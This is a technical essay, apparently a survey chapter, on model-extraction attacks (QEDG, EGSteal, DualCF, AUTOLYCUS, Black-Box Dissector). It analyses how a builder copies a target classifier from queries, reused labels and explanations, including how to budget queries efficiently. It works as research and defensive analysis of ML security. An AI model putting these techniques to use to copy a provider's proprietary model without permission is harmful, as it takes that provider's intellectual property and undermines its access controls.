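A label may also carry over because the original input is far from the decision boundary. *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) relies on this idea. Its method, QEDG, copies image classifiers from hard labels without using any real images. A generator produces artificial images, the target labels them, and the builder stores both. Whenever the current surrogate agrees with the target on a stored image, QEDG flips the image horizontally or vertically, or rotates it, and trains the surrogate on the result with the old label. If they disagree, QEDG trains on the original image and gives it more weight (five times as much in the experiments). QEDG doesn't store the edited images, so each training pass can create new ones.

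Pei and colleagues introduced this rule because an earlier method, HEE, applied strong augmentation to its stored images, which can change their labels. They checked their gentler edits by comparing the target's labels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 images before and after editing. They describe the share of unchanged labels as high, and explain that images on which the models agree are further from the target's decision boundary, so simple edits are less likely to change their labels.

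The check is direct evidence that these edits often preserve the label. Ma and colleagues provide no such evidence for their edits. But the check covers only images on which the surrogate and target agreed. Without the same figures for the other images, we can't tell whether labels are more stable when the models agree or whether flips and rotations seldom change them either way.

Agreement is also a poor measure of distance from the target's boundary. Suppose inputs lie on a line, the target switches class at 0.50, and the surrogate switches at 0.55. Both models give the same label to an input at 0.49, although moving it to 0.51 would change the target's label. The rule excludes only inputs between 0.50 and 0.55. As the surrogate improves, this strip narrows and the rule admits more inputs near the target's boundary. The surrogate has also trained on the stored images, so it may agree with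 the target on an image only because it has memorised the label.

The design of the generator makes this more of a concern. It tries to produce images that the surrogate finds hard to classify, by reducing the variance of the surrogate's $K$ class outputs $s_1,\dots,s_K$ for an image $x$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(S(x))=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(s_k(x)-\bar s(x)\big)^2,$$

where $\bar s$ is their average. The variance is zero when all classes are equally likely. Another part of the generator's objective spreads the images out along the boundaries between classes. This helps the builder find inputs on which the two models differ, but it also means that many images start out close to the surrogate's boundary, and so probably close to the target's boundary once the surrogate is a good copy. The reused labels depend on some of these same images being far from it.

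Flipping a photograph also usually changes most of its pixels, so even if the original is far enough from the decision boundary to keep its label under small changes, that is little evidence that the flipped version will keep it. A target may keep its label for a mirrored frog because its training included mirrored images. If so, the edit works because the target has learned that symmetry, and there is no reason to expect the label to carry over under an edit that its training didn't include, such as a new background.

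Distance can guarantee that the label carries over when the builder knows how far an edit can move the target's scores. Let $m$ be the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. If an edit changes every class score by less than $m/2$, the label stays the same. In the three-node example, the gap was 0.33, so the guarantee covers changes below about 0.17. It doesn't cover dropping node 3, which changed the scores by 0.67 and 1.5. A target that returns softmax probabilities reveals the gap, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the top two probabilities, here $\ln(0.583/0.417)\approx 0.33$. Soft labels could therefore help a builder decide which inputs to edit, even if the builder reuses only the hard labels, but they don't show how much a given edit will change the scores.

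### Estimating the flip rate

A builder can avoid most of these theoretical questions by sending a few randomly chosen edited samples to the target and measuring what share get a label other than the reused one. That share estimates the flip rate.

If none of $n$ checked samples has flipped, the flip rate $r$ may still be above zero. A rate of $r$ produces no flips in $n$ independent checks with probability $(1-r)^n$. Rates for which this probability is below 5% are implausible, which leaves

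$$r\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 100 checks and no flips, the builder can be 95% confident that the flip rate is below about 3%. Any flips among the checks raise this limit:

| Edited samples checked | Flips found | 95% upper limit on the flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 10.2% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

These limits hold only if the checks are independent. Edited samples from the same original often keep or lose their label together, because they all depend on the same guess about which features matter. Suppose the builder checks 20 edited versions of each of five originals, and the versions of each original either all keep the label or all lose it. The 100 queries then amount to only five independent checks, and with no flips the limit is 45%. Checking one edited version of each of 100 originals is safer.

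The overall flip rate can be low even when one class has a high rate. If a tenth of the edited samples belong to a class in which 30% of labels flip, and no other labels flip, the overall rate is only 3%. A builder who cares about that class has to check it separately. The estimate also applies only to the edits tested, so a builder who starts deleting more nodes or replacing more of each image has to estimate the rate again. If the builder tries ten settings and keeps the one with the fewest flips, that setting will look better than it is unless the builder then tests it on a fresh sample.

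When a target's output is partly random, as with the spiking network that Moshruba and Parsa tested, some label changes that follow an edit are not caused by it. Querying some of the original samples a second time shows how often the label changes without any edit.

Each query used for checking also gives a correct label for an edited sample, so that sample can join the training set. With a budget of 1,000 queries, 100 checks leave 900 for new inputs, and the training set still contains 1,000 labels directly from the target.

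### What wrong labels do to training

The damage from a given flip rate depends on where the wrong labels fall. If they are scattered at random, a surrogate with enough data can still learn the right class. For example, if there are two classes and 3% of the labels are wrong in every part of the input space, a surrogate trained to predict probabilities would settle on 97% for the correct class instead of 100%. The wrong labels lower its confidence without changing its decisions. However, the surrogate may need more data to reach those decisions, and a flexible surrogate with little data may memorise some of the errors.

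Errors in reused labels usually cluster in particular groups of inputs. In the first section's loan example, the lender made an exception for applicants who earned over 200,000. Every refusal reused for an applicant above that income is wrong, so the flip rate among those labels is 100%.

If the builder queries 1,000 applications, makes 20 edited versions of each, and gives 600 of the 20,000 versions the wrong label, the flip rate is 3%. Suppose all 600 are refusals of high earners with more than three missed payments, and only three of the queried applicants belong to that group, all of whom the lender approved. If the 20 edited versions of each are correct approvals that stay within the group, the training data for that group will contain 63 approvals and 600 refusals, and the surrogate will probably learn to refuse these applicants. If the wrong labels had been spread evenly, only about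 20 of the group's 663 labels would have been wrong, and the surrogate would probably have learned to approve them.

Making more edited versions doesn't help, because the wrong refusals grow in the same proportion as the correct approvals. The builder needs to query more high earners with missed payments, or stop varying income. A few checks might reveal the problem, but at a flip rate of 3%, a sample of 30 edited applications has a 40% chance of containing no flips.

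### A bound on queries when answers are imperfect

Pei and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of queries that a builder needs if the target sometimes gives wrong answers. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, had proved the same bound for providers that deliberately return some wrong labels. Let $q$ be the number of queries that a learning method needs when every answer is correct, in order to reach a chosen error with probability at least $1-\delta$. Let $p$ be the highest probability, over all inputs, that an answer is wrong. If $p$ is below 1/2, the builder can reach the same error with probability at least $1-2\delta$ using

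$$Q=\frac{8}{(1-2p)^2}\;q\,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

queries. The proof relies on repetition. The builder sends each input $R=\frac{8}{(1-2p)^2}\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$ times and keeps the most frequent answer. A standard inequality for repeated independent trials limits the probability of a wrong majority to $\exp\!\big(-R(1-2p)^2/8\big)$, which equals $\delta/q$ for this choice of $R$. Over all $q$ inputs, the probability of even one wrong majority is then at most $\delta$.

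For a learner that needs 1,000 correct answers, with $\delta=0.05$, the bound gives:

| Probability of a wrong answer, $p$ | Factor $8/(1-2p)^2$ | Repetitions per input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 124 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 495 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 1,981 |

These numbers are enough but not always necessary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied a linear handwritten-digit classifier with 64 input features. They needed 900 queries when all the answers were right and 36,546, about 41 times as many, when 40% were wrong at random. In theLATTER case they used a different learning algorithm, which tolerates errors without taking a vote on every input.

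The bound doesn't cover errors in reused labels. A majority vote works because each repetition is another chance for the target to output the correct label. A reused label is a copy of the target's output for a different input, so attaching it to 100 edited samples adds no votes about any of them. Pei and colleagues attribute the repetitions in their proof partly to data augmentation. That would be valid if QEDG queried the target again for each augmented image, but it doesn't.

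The condition on $p$ also fails. If the target always gives the same answer to the same input, the reused label for an edited sample is either right or wrong, so its probability of error is 0 or 1. The bound uses the highest probability over all inputs, and a single wrong label makes that 1. A flip rate of 3% can't replace $p$ because it is an average over edited samples.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues discuss a related failure, in which a provider's answers to some inputs are wrong at least half the time. The most frequent answer to those inputs may then be wrong, and the proof no longer works. They tested a system that draws a slightly different linear classifier for every query. Its answers were wrong about half the time on average for inputs near the boundary, so voting could not recover the labels. Their learning algorithms made most of their queries in that area.

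A simpler bound does hold for systematic errors. Let $e$ be the share of edited samples on which the surrogate's prediction differs from the reused label, and $r$ the flip rate. Whenever the surrogate and the target disagree on an edited sample, at least one of them differs from the reused label, so they disagree on at most $e+r$ of the edited samples. If the surrogate differs from 2% of the reused labels and 3% of those labels are wrong, it disagrees with the target on at most 5% of the samples. If it matches all the reused labels, it disagrees with the target on exactly 3%, however many edited samples the builder makes. This bound applies to edited samples like those in the training set, and fidelity on real inputs can be higher or lower.

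## What edited samples teach the surrogate

Even if every reused label is right, an edited sample contains no new answer from the target. The builder computes it from the original query, its label and its explanation, so it can't reveal anything about the target that those three did not. Let $D$ be the record of all the queries and everything the target returned for them, let $R$ be the random choices the builder makes while editing, and let $\tilde D=h(D,R)$ be the resulting edited samples. If $R$ has nothing to do with the target $f$, then

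$$I(f;\,D,\tilde D)=I(f;\,D),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, is the average number of bits of uncertainty about $f$ that a record removes. A yes-or-no label removes at most one bit, and twenty edited copies of the same loan application don't raise that limit.

An explanation can contain much more information than a label. A ranking of a molecule's 20 atoms is one of $20!$ possible orders, so it can remove up to $\log_2(20!)\approx 61$ bits of uncertainty. But the builder gets that information by querying the target, and editing only uses it. If the target returns only labels and the builder computes the importance scores on the surrogate, the ranking also comes from labels the builder already had.

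Editing can still improve the surrogate, because many surrogates fit the same answers and the edited samples favour those that ignore the edited features. In effect, the builder adds an assumption about the target in the form of data. Pukdee, Sam and Kolter (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, explicitly treat explanations as constraints that a model must satisfy. They show that, for linear models and two-layer neural networks, gradient constraints reduce the Rademacher complexity of the remaining models, a measure of how well those models can fit random labels. For example, requiring a zero gradient for contact preference would exclude every linear surrogate that uses that feature.

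### Four queries and eight samples

A builder has queried the lender about four applicants:

| Applicant | Missed payments | Contact preference | Lender's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | email | refuse |
| 2 | 4 | email | refuse |
| 3 | 1 | post | approve |
| 4 | 0 | post | approve |

Surrogate A refuses anyone with more than three missed payments, and surrogate B refuses anyone who prefers email. Both fit all four answers. The builder then assumes that contact preference is non-decisive, swaps it in each application, and reuses the labels:

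| Edited from | Missed payments | Contact preference | Reused label | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | post | refuse | refuse | approve |
| 2 | 4 | post | refuse | refuse | approve |
| 3 | 1 | email | approve | approve | refuse |
| 4 | 0 | email | approve | approve | refuse |

Surrogate A fits all eight samples and surrogate B fits only four, so training now favours A.

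In practice, training often produces a mixture of A and B. Let $a$ be 1 for more than three missed payments and −1 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 for email and −1 for post. Suppose the surrogate computes the score $w_1a+w_2b$ and is trained to output 1 for refusal and −1 for approval. Any weights with $w_1+w_2=1$ fit the four queries, and the smallest such weights are ½ and ½. With these weights, every edited application scores 0, which indicates neither refusal nor approval. Training on the edited samples adds the condition $w_1-w_2=1$, which leaves only $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$.

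If the lender refused everyone who prefers email, the four answers would have been the same, and so would the eight samples. Training would then reject surrogate B, the correct copy. The eight samples are consistent with both lenders, so the preference for A comes entirely from the builder's assumption. The builder could tell the lenders apart with an accurate explanation from the lender, or with a fifth query for an applicant with five missed payments who prefers post, whom one lender would refuse and the other would approve.

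Coincidences like this are common when queries are few. If an irrelevant yes-or-no field takes each value with equal probability, it has a 2/16 chance of matching four labels exactly or being their exact reverse. Among 100 such fields, about 12 would do so. After ten queries, the expected number falls to 0.2. If the surrogate already ignores an irrelevant field, training on samples with that field edited won't improve it, because it makes no errors on them to correct.

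### What a known invariance is worth

A model is invariant to a change in its input if the change never alters its output. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, calculate how much less data is needed to learn a function when its invariances are known. They study kernel ridge regression, which predicts a number by fitting a smooth function to noisy measurements. The inputs come from a smooth, bounded space $\mathcal M$, such as the surface of a sphere. The true function $f^*$ is invariant to every transformation in a group $G$, a set that contains the reverse of each of its transformations and the combination of any two.

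If the fitted function $\hat f$ has to be invariant as well, and the penalty on rough functions has its best value, then after $n$ measurements

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal R(\hat f)-\mathcal R(f^*)\big]\;\le\;32\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\frac{\omega_d}{(2\pi)^d}\,\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal M/G)}{n}\right)^{\frac{s}{s+d/2}}\|f^*\|^{\frac{d}{s+d/2}}.$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the expected squared error and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the noise. $\mathcal M/G$ is the input space when all transformed versions of an input count as one point, $d$ is its dimension, and $\omega_d$ is the volume of the unit ball in $d$ dimensions. The smoothness of the functions is described by $s>d/2$, $\kappa=2s/d-1$, and $\|f^*\|$ is the Sobolev norm, which is larger for rougher functions. This version applies if $f^*$ is as smooth as the functions the method can fit.

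For a finite group, $\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal M/G)$ is the volume of $\mathcal M$ divided by the number of transformations $|G|$, provided that each transformation except "do nothing" moves some inputs. The bound then depends on $n$ only through the product $n|G|$, so $n$ measurements give the same bound as $n|G|$ measurements without the invariance. With $d=2$ and $s=2$, the exponent is 2/3, and a group of eight transformations divides the bound by $8^{2/3}=4$. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that no other method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. The gain in effective sample size may be smaller with few measurements. In the analysis of *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021), it approaches $|G|$ only as $n$ grows.

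Edited samples don't meet this theorem's conditions. The theorem requires the same transformations for every input, but non-decisive features differ between applicants. It applies to predicting noisy numbers rather than classes. It also assumes that the fitted function is invariant everywhere, while edited samples only encourage invariance around the inputs the builder has queried.

If a field never matters for any applicant, the builder can leave it out of the surrogate's inputs, which enforces the invariance completely without edited samples. Editing is more useful for a field such as income that matters for only some applicants, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

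### Twenty variants and twenty queries

Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, study the same question for classifiers. They call the set of all transformed versions of an input its orbit. To measure how much data a class of models needs, they start from its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. One of their examples has $k$ upright images and $n$ rotations of each. Neural networks flexible enough to label all the rotated images arbitrarily have a VC dimension of $nk$. If all the rotations of an image must have the same label, the corresponding measure is only $k$, because one label determines the labels of the whole orbit and a second label from that orbit adds no information.

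This is consistent with the theorem, in which one measurement was equivalent to $|G|$ measurements. With 100 orbits of 20 inputs each, and no pattern linking the labels of different orbits, a builder who doesn't know about the invariance needs all 2,000 labels. A builder who knows about it needs only 100, one from each orbit, so the invariance reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 20. One query with 19 edited variants gives labels for 20 inputs, and 20 queries in different orbits, with 19 variants each, give labels for 400.

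Shao and colleagues also examine ordinary data augmentation, which treats transformed inputs like any other training data. They find that it helps but is not optimal when some model in the class fits all the transformed inputs. When no model does, it can reduce accuracy even if every transformed label is correct. For example, a model that can classify upright cars but not upside-down ones might get worse at upright cars if trained on both. A small surrogate could similarly lose accuracy on real applicants if it is also trained on impossible ones. When no model fits all the transformed inputs, the optimal methods treat original and transformed data differently, so a builder has reason to record which samples are edited and perhaps to give them less weight.

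*How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) expresses the benefit of augmentation as a number of extra real samples. If $f_{\text{aug}}(n)$ and $f_{\text{ref}}(n)$ describe a model's performance after $n$ real samples with and without augmentation, then augmentation is worth

$$v(n)=f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(n)\big)-n$$

samples. If a surrogate with 1,000 queries and some edited samples does as well as one with 1,300 queries and no edited samples, the editing was worth 300 queries. The paper found that augmentations inconsistent with the real data lost their benefit as the amount of real data grew. An edit that is worth 300 queries at a budget of 1,000 may therefore be worth nothing at 10,000.

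### Editing the decisive features

Unlike EGSteal, some earlier methods edit the features that decided the target's answer, to find where the answer changes. The old label is then likely to be wrong, so the builder needs a new answer from the target, as in Jacobian-based augmentation. But the new answer can contain information that the builder could not have computed from earlier answers.

*DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) assumes that the target returns counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision. An earlier attack trained the surrogate on each query and its counterfactual, but this can put the boundary in the wrong place. If a lender approves incomes above 50,000 and the builder queries an income of 10,000, the counterfactual might be 51,000. A surrogate that sets its boundary halfway between the two would place it at 30,500.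 DualCF sends the counterfactual back to the target to get a second one, perhaps 49,000, and trains the surrogate on 49,000 and 51,000 instead. The halfway point is then 50,000, which matches the lender's boundary.

Wang and colleagues prove that one pair of counterfactuals is enough to copy a two-class linear classifier exactly. Their proof assumes that each counterfactual lies in the direction of the gradient and that both are equally far from the boundary. The boundary then passes through the midpoint of the pair and is perpendicular to the line between the two points. If the counterfactuals are (4, 5) and (1, 1), the midpoint is (2.5, 3) and the difference is (3, 4), so the boundary is $3u+4v=19.5$.

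The DualCF paper leaves nonlinear targets as an open problem in theory but tests the method on small neural networks, using two artificial datasets, two credit datasets and one of Boston house prices. Averaged over 100 runs, DualCF or a variant that also trains on the original queries agreed best with the target when queries were few, and the advantage shrank as the number of queries grew. DualCF calls the target twice for each starting input, while the earlier attack calls it once. In the paper's illustration with three starting inputs, DualCF therefore makes six calls and the earlier attack makes three. If the main comparison also counts starting inputs rather than calls, it overstates DualCF's efficiency.

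AUTOLYCUS, from 2023, works with feature rankings instead of counterfactuals. Starting from a few samples per class, it alters the top-ranked features one at a time or all at once, and each altered sample costs a new query. Oksuz and colleagues compared it with earlier attacks that copied the target without any disagreement on the test data:

| Data and target | AUTOLYCUS queries | AUTOLYCUS agreement | Earlier attack's queries |
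|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, decision tree | 10 | 100% | 246 |
| Iris, logistic regression | 100 | 100% | 644 |
| Breast cancer, logistic regression | 100 | 99.2% | 644 to 1,485 |
| Adult income, logistic regression | 1,000 | 99.8% | 1,485 |
| Adult income, decision tree | 1,000 | 93.7% | 18,323 |

The perfect agreement on Iris is weaker evidence than it looks because the test set had only about 22 flowers (15% of 150). By the rule for estimating flip rates, that result is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 13%. For the Adult income tree, AUTOLYCUS used about a twentieth as many queries as the earlier attack but disagreed with the target on one person in sixteen. The comparison doesn't show how well the earlier attack would have done if it had stopped at 1,000 queries.

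*Black-Box Dissector* (2021) tries to recover information that a hard label leaves out. In one example, a bird classifier gave a photograph a 13.6% probability of "Anna hummingbird" and an 11.7% probability of "common yellowthroat", based on different parts of the picture. The hard label gives only "Anna hummingbird". If the builder covers the part that looks like a hummingbird and queries again, the target may return "common yellowthroat".

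For each picture it has queried, the method makes several versions with a rectangle erased, usually where the surrogate's importance map is strongest. It keeps the version that most reduces the surrogate's confidence in the original label. Of the kept versions, it sends the target those the surrogate classifies most confidently. If the target's label changes, the builder learns about another class in the picture. If the label stays the same, the surrogate's map was probably wrong, and training on both the original and the edited picture can correct it.

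These queries come out of the same budget as new pictures. With 30,000 queries in total, the surrogates in *Black-Box Dissector* agreed with their targets more often than those of the best earlier method on all four datasets:

| Dataset | *Black-Box Dissector* | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 82.1% | 76.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.3% | 90.5% |
| Caltech256 (objects) | 66.3% | 61.2% |
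| CUBS200 (birds) | 48.5% | 37.7% |

On the last two datasets, the method also selected its new pictures for variety.

Another part of *Black-Box Dissector* uses no queries. It erases random parts of unlabelled images, averages the surrogate's own predictions on the erased versions, and uses the average as a soft label for the original. These labels contain no new information about the target, yet without them accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 80.5% to 79.0%. The assumption that small random erasures should not change a prediction was apparently useful in itself.

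### Reused and fresh answers

The most direct comparison of reused and fresh answers comes from knowledge distillation. In *Knowledge distillation*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained a small student network to match the class probabilities of a large teacher. The student trains on a different random crop of each picture in every pass through the data (epoch). The researchers either computed the teacher's answer once per picture and reused it for every crop (a fixed teacher), or computed a fresh answer from each crop the student trained on (a consistent teacher).

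The table gives the student's accuracy on ImageNet. The teacher's own accuracy was 83.0%.

| Epochs | Reused answers | Fresh answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 73.75% | 74.95% | 1.20 |
| 300 | 77.76% | 80.08% | 2.32 |
| 1,200 | 78.11% | 81.15% | 3.04 |
| 4,800 | 77.56% | 81.58% | 4.02 |
| 9,600 | 76.95% | 81.76% | 4.81 |

Accuracy peaked at 1,200 epochs and then fell with reused answers, but was still rising at 9,600 epochs with fresh ones. On a small set of flower photographs, students with a fixed teacher matched their training labels much more closely than the others but performed worse on new pictures. A surrogate's fit to its reused labels can therefore be a misleading sign of how well it imitates the target.

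When the teacher's answer is reused, it describes the original picture rather than the edited one the student sees. If the original shows a dog and a ball, and a crop contains only the ball, the old probabilities are still highest for "dog". Beyer and colleagues point out that strong augmentation carries this risk whenever the labels are fixed. If the teacher answers again for each edited picture, the student can learn how the teacher responds even to badly distorted ones. In one test, a student trained only on photographs of food, with the teacher's probabilities for pet breeds, reached roughly 30% accuracy on real pets, which it could not have learned to do from the photographs' original labels.

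Reusing answers takes one query for each of the roughly 1.26 million training pictures, while getting fresh answers in each of 300 epochs takes about 377 million queries. At a hypothetical price of one dollar per thousand predictions, fresh answers would cost about $376,000 more and improve accuracy by 2.3 points.

These results may also exaggerate the harm from reusing labels in a surrogate, for three reasons. The crops were random, so they could remove the decisive part of a picture, which the builder of a surrogate would try to keep. The answers were soft labels, which are harder to reuse than hard ones. And the experiment measured accuracy rather than fidelity. A builder who can't get fresh answers for edited samples may still do better by reusing the old answers than by not editing at all. Beyer and colleagues report that their worst fixed-teacher method on the flower photographs was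 the one without random crops, where the student saw the same resized picture every time.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) questions Beyer and colleagues' other recommendation, to train for a very long time. It finds that with a large amount of training text, a student with the best choice of teacher does no better than a model trained directly on the text. But its experiments use no augmentation, so they don't test whether an answer can be reused for an altered input.

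### Where to spend the next query

A builder with one query left can use it on a new input or an edited one, or can add an edited sample with its reused label without using the query. In the four-query example, a new applicant with six missed payments who prefers email would not help the builder choose between surrogates A and B, since both predict a refusal. A copy of applicant 1 edited to prefer post would let the builder choose between them. So would a real applicant with the same details, but one might be hard to find. If 95% of refused applicants prefer email, the builder would have to check 20 of them on average to find one who doesn't.

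The value of a query also depends on how uncertain its answer is. If the builder believes that an edited sample keeps its label with probability $p$, and there are two classes, the target's answer is worth on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 0.19 bits for $p=0.97$ and 0.88 bits for $p=0.7$, compared with 1 bit for a new input that could equally well be in either class. A builder who is 97% sure of a label therefore gains little from checking that one sample, and can reuse the label or leave the sample out. At 70%, a query is worth almost as much as one on a completely uncertain new input, and the reused label would be wrong three times in ten. A check is worth more than $H(p)$ suggests if it tests an assumption behind many other reused labels.

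New inputs have the further advantage of bringing in different labels. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*, copied a CIFAR-10 classifier with several sets of queries and measured how evenly its answers were spread over the ten classes. They used entropy, which is at most $\ln 10\approx 2.30$ here:

| Pictures sent to the target | Entropy of the answers | Surrogate's accuracy |
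|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | 1.05 | 18.4% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 1.10 | 36.9% |
| Random noise | 1.20 | 32.8% |
| Synthetic pictures from their method | 1.95 | 88.5% |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 2.16 | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.30 | 92.5% |

Six sets of pictures are too few to prove that diversity causes the higher accuracy, and the sets also differ in how closely they resemble the target's training data. However, the synthetic pictures looked little like CIFAR-10 and still worked well. If a builder makes the same number of edited versions of every query and reuses the hard labels, the class proportions stay the same, so editing can't make up for a class missing from the queries.

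*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) concludes that access to data like the target's own matters more than the method for choosing queries. In its cost example, people could label the 60,000 pictures in CIFAR-10 for about $2,400. An attack with 20 million synthetic queries would be cheaper only if each answer cost less than $0.00012. An attack with 3,000 real pictures, which the paper found could be enough to copy a model, would break even at $0.80 per answer.

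Queries are therefore usually best used on real inputs until all of them are labelled. A builder with 3,000 real applications and a limit of 10,000 queries has 7,000 queries left after labelling them all, and can use those to check edited applications.

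## What the experiments show

The most direct evidence on reused labels comes from experiments with EGSteal, which copies molecule classifiers, and QEDG, which copies image classifiers. Both methods do more than reuse labels, so a good surrogate is not in itself evidence that the reused labels helped.

### The tests of EGSteal

Ma and colleagues presented EGSteal at NeurIPS in 2025 and tested it on seven collections of molecules: NCI1, NCI109, AIDS, Mutagenicity, HIV, Tox21 and BACE. They set aside 40% of each collection for training the target, 20% for testing, and 40% as a pool for the builder's queries. The builder usually queried the target with 30% of this pool, or 12% of the collection. This is 0.3 queries for every molecule set aside for training the target, which is within the usual range for attacks with real data. For HIV, a larger collection, the builder used 10% of the pool.

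Each result is the average of five runs with different random seeds. The paper gives no spread for the target models' performance, so all five runs probably copied the same trained target.

Ma and colleagues measured AUC, fidelity and Kendall's tau. AUC, like accuracy, compares the surrogate with the true labels. It is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive molecule higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50%. Fidelity and Kendall's tau compare the surrogate with the target. Kendall's tau measures how closely the two models' rankings of each molecule's atoms agree.

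Edited samples are only one of EGSteal's two components. The other trains the surrogate to rank the atoms in the same order as the target. Ma and colleagues match the order rather than the scores because different explanation methods produce scores on very different scales. For any two atoms, let $\Delta$ be the surrogate's score for the atom that the target ranks higher, minus its score for the other atom. The loss for this pair is

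$$\ln\big(1+e^{-\Delta}\big),$$

which shrinks as the surrogate puts the right atom further ahead.

Suppose the target ranks three atoms in the order 1, 2, 3, and the surrogate scores them 0.4, 0.5 and −0.1. The surrogate puts atoms 1 and 2 in the wrong order, and that pair has a loss of 0.74. The two correctly ordered pairs have losses of 0.47 and 0.44. The alignment loss $l_{\text{align}}$ is the average over all pairs, which is 0.55 here. It would fall to 0.52 if the surrogate swapped its scores for atoms 1 and 2.

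The surrogate then minimises

$$\sum_{\mathcal G\,\in\,\mathcal D_Q\cup\mathcal D_A}\big(l_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\, l_{\text{align}}\big),$$

where $\mathcal D_Q$ contains the queried graphs and $\mathcal D_A$ the edited ones, $l_{\text{pred}}$ penalises wrong labels, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the alignment.

A molecule with 20 atoms has 190 pairs of atoms, so each query gives the surrogate one label and 190 comparisons to learn from. Editing adds no new answers from the target, so one might expect alignment to contribute more than editing.

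### Results with the default settings

The table compares EGSteal with the plain baseline, trained only on the target's predictions, and with GNNStealing, a 2022 method that also uses the target's class probabilities. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | AUC, baseline | AUC, GNNStealing | AUC, EGSteal | Fidelity, baseline | Fidelity, GNNStealing | Fidelity, EGSteal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
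| NCI1 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 80.7 | 76.2 | 80.4 | 87.8 |
| NCI109 | 71.1 | 75.2 | 78.1 | 74.4 | 76.7 | 86.0 |
| AIDS | 89.8 | 90.7 | 93.4 | 87.7 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 79.2 | 81.7 | 82.2 | 80.7 | 85.1 | 88.8 |

On NCI1, EGSteal's surrogate disagreed with the target on 12% of the test molecules, compared with 24% for the baseline. The standard deviations were 0.5 and 1.9 points, so chance can't explain the gap. The surrogate's AUC was within a point of the target's 81.7%. On Mutagenicity, however, EGSteal's lead in AUC over GNNStealing was only half a point, less than its standard deviation of 1.2.

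The rankings also improved, with Kendall's tau rising from 0.15 to 0.42 on NCI1 and from 0.36 to 0.63 on AIDS. This is the least surprising result, because the alignment loss trains the surrogate to produce the ranking agreement that tau measures.

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend comparing attacks only if they assume the same knowledge, and they count explanations as a richer output than labels or probabilities. By that standard, EGSteal is most fairly compared with MRME and DET, two older methods that also use explanations. MRME trains the surrogate to match the target's gradients, and DET learns features from the explanations with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input. Their fidelity on NCI1 was 76.6% and 71.3%, about the same as the baseline or worse, so explanations alone don't guarantee a better surrogate. But Ma and colleagues had to adapt both methods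 to graphs, which may have lowered their fidelity.

Ma and colleagues also varied the query budget from 10% to 50% of the pool. EGSteal beat the baseline at every budget, and its lead was larger when queries were few. Edited samples should help most with few queries, but so should the extra information from explanations, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

In another test, Ma and colleagues trained a target on NCI109 and queried it with molecules from NCI109, NCI1 or AIDS. Oliynyk and colleagues found no attack on image classifiers that combined explanations with data from a different source, so this setting is unusual. Ma and colleagues used 16 features of each molecule's structure, such as the average number of bonds per atom, to measure how far apart the collections were. NCI1 was very close to NCI109, at a distance of 0.016, and AIDS was further away, at 0.343. EGSteal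 did better than the baseline with both, but with AIDS its tau was only 0.07, compared with −0.01 for the baseline. A tau of 0.07 means that the surrogate and target put about 53% of atom pairs in the same order.

These distances don't account for which elements the atoms are. NCI1 also uses 37 numbers to describe each atom, while NCI109 uses 38, so Ma and colleagues added a zero to each NCI1 atom's description. They don't say whether the other 37 numbers mean the same thing in both collections. If the meanings don't match, some of the difference comes from the encoding rather than the chemistry.

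### Other targets and other explanations

The large gains in the table come from a favourable case in which target and surrogate were both GINs. Ma and colleagues assume that the builder doesn't know the target's architecture, and Oliynyk and colleagues advise using a different architecture for the surrogate under that assumption. The gains were smaller when the target was a GCN or a GAT, a graph network that weights messages by attention. This table gives EGSteal's gain in fidelity over the baseline, in percentage points:

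| Dataset | GIN target | GCN target | GAT target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 5.6 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Mutagenicity | 8.1 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

On NCI1, EGSteal's gain over the baseline fell from 11.6 points with a GIN target to 0.5 with a GCN target, partly because the baseline already agreed more often with GCN targets and so had less room for improvement. That can't fully explain the drop, because EGSteal removed almost half of the baseline's disagreements with the GIN but only 4% of those with the GCN.

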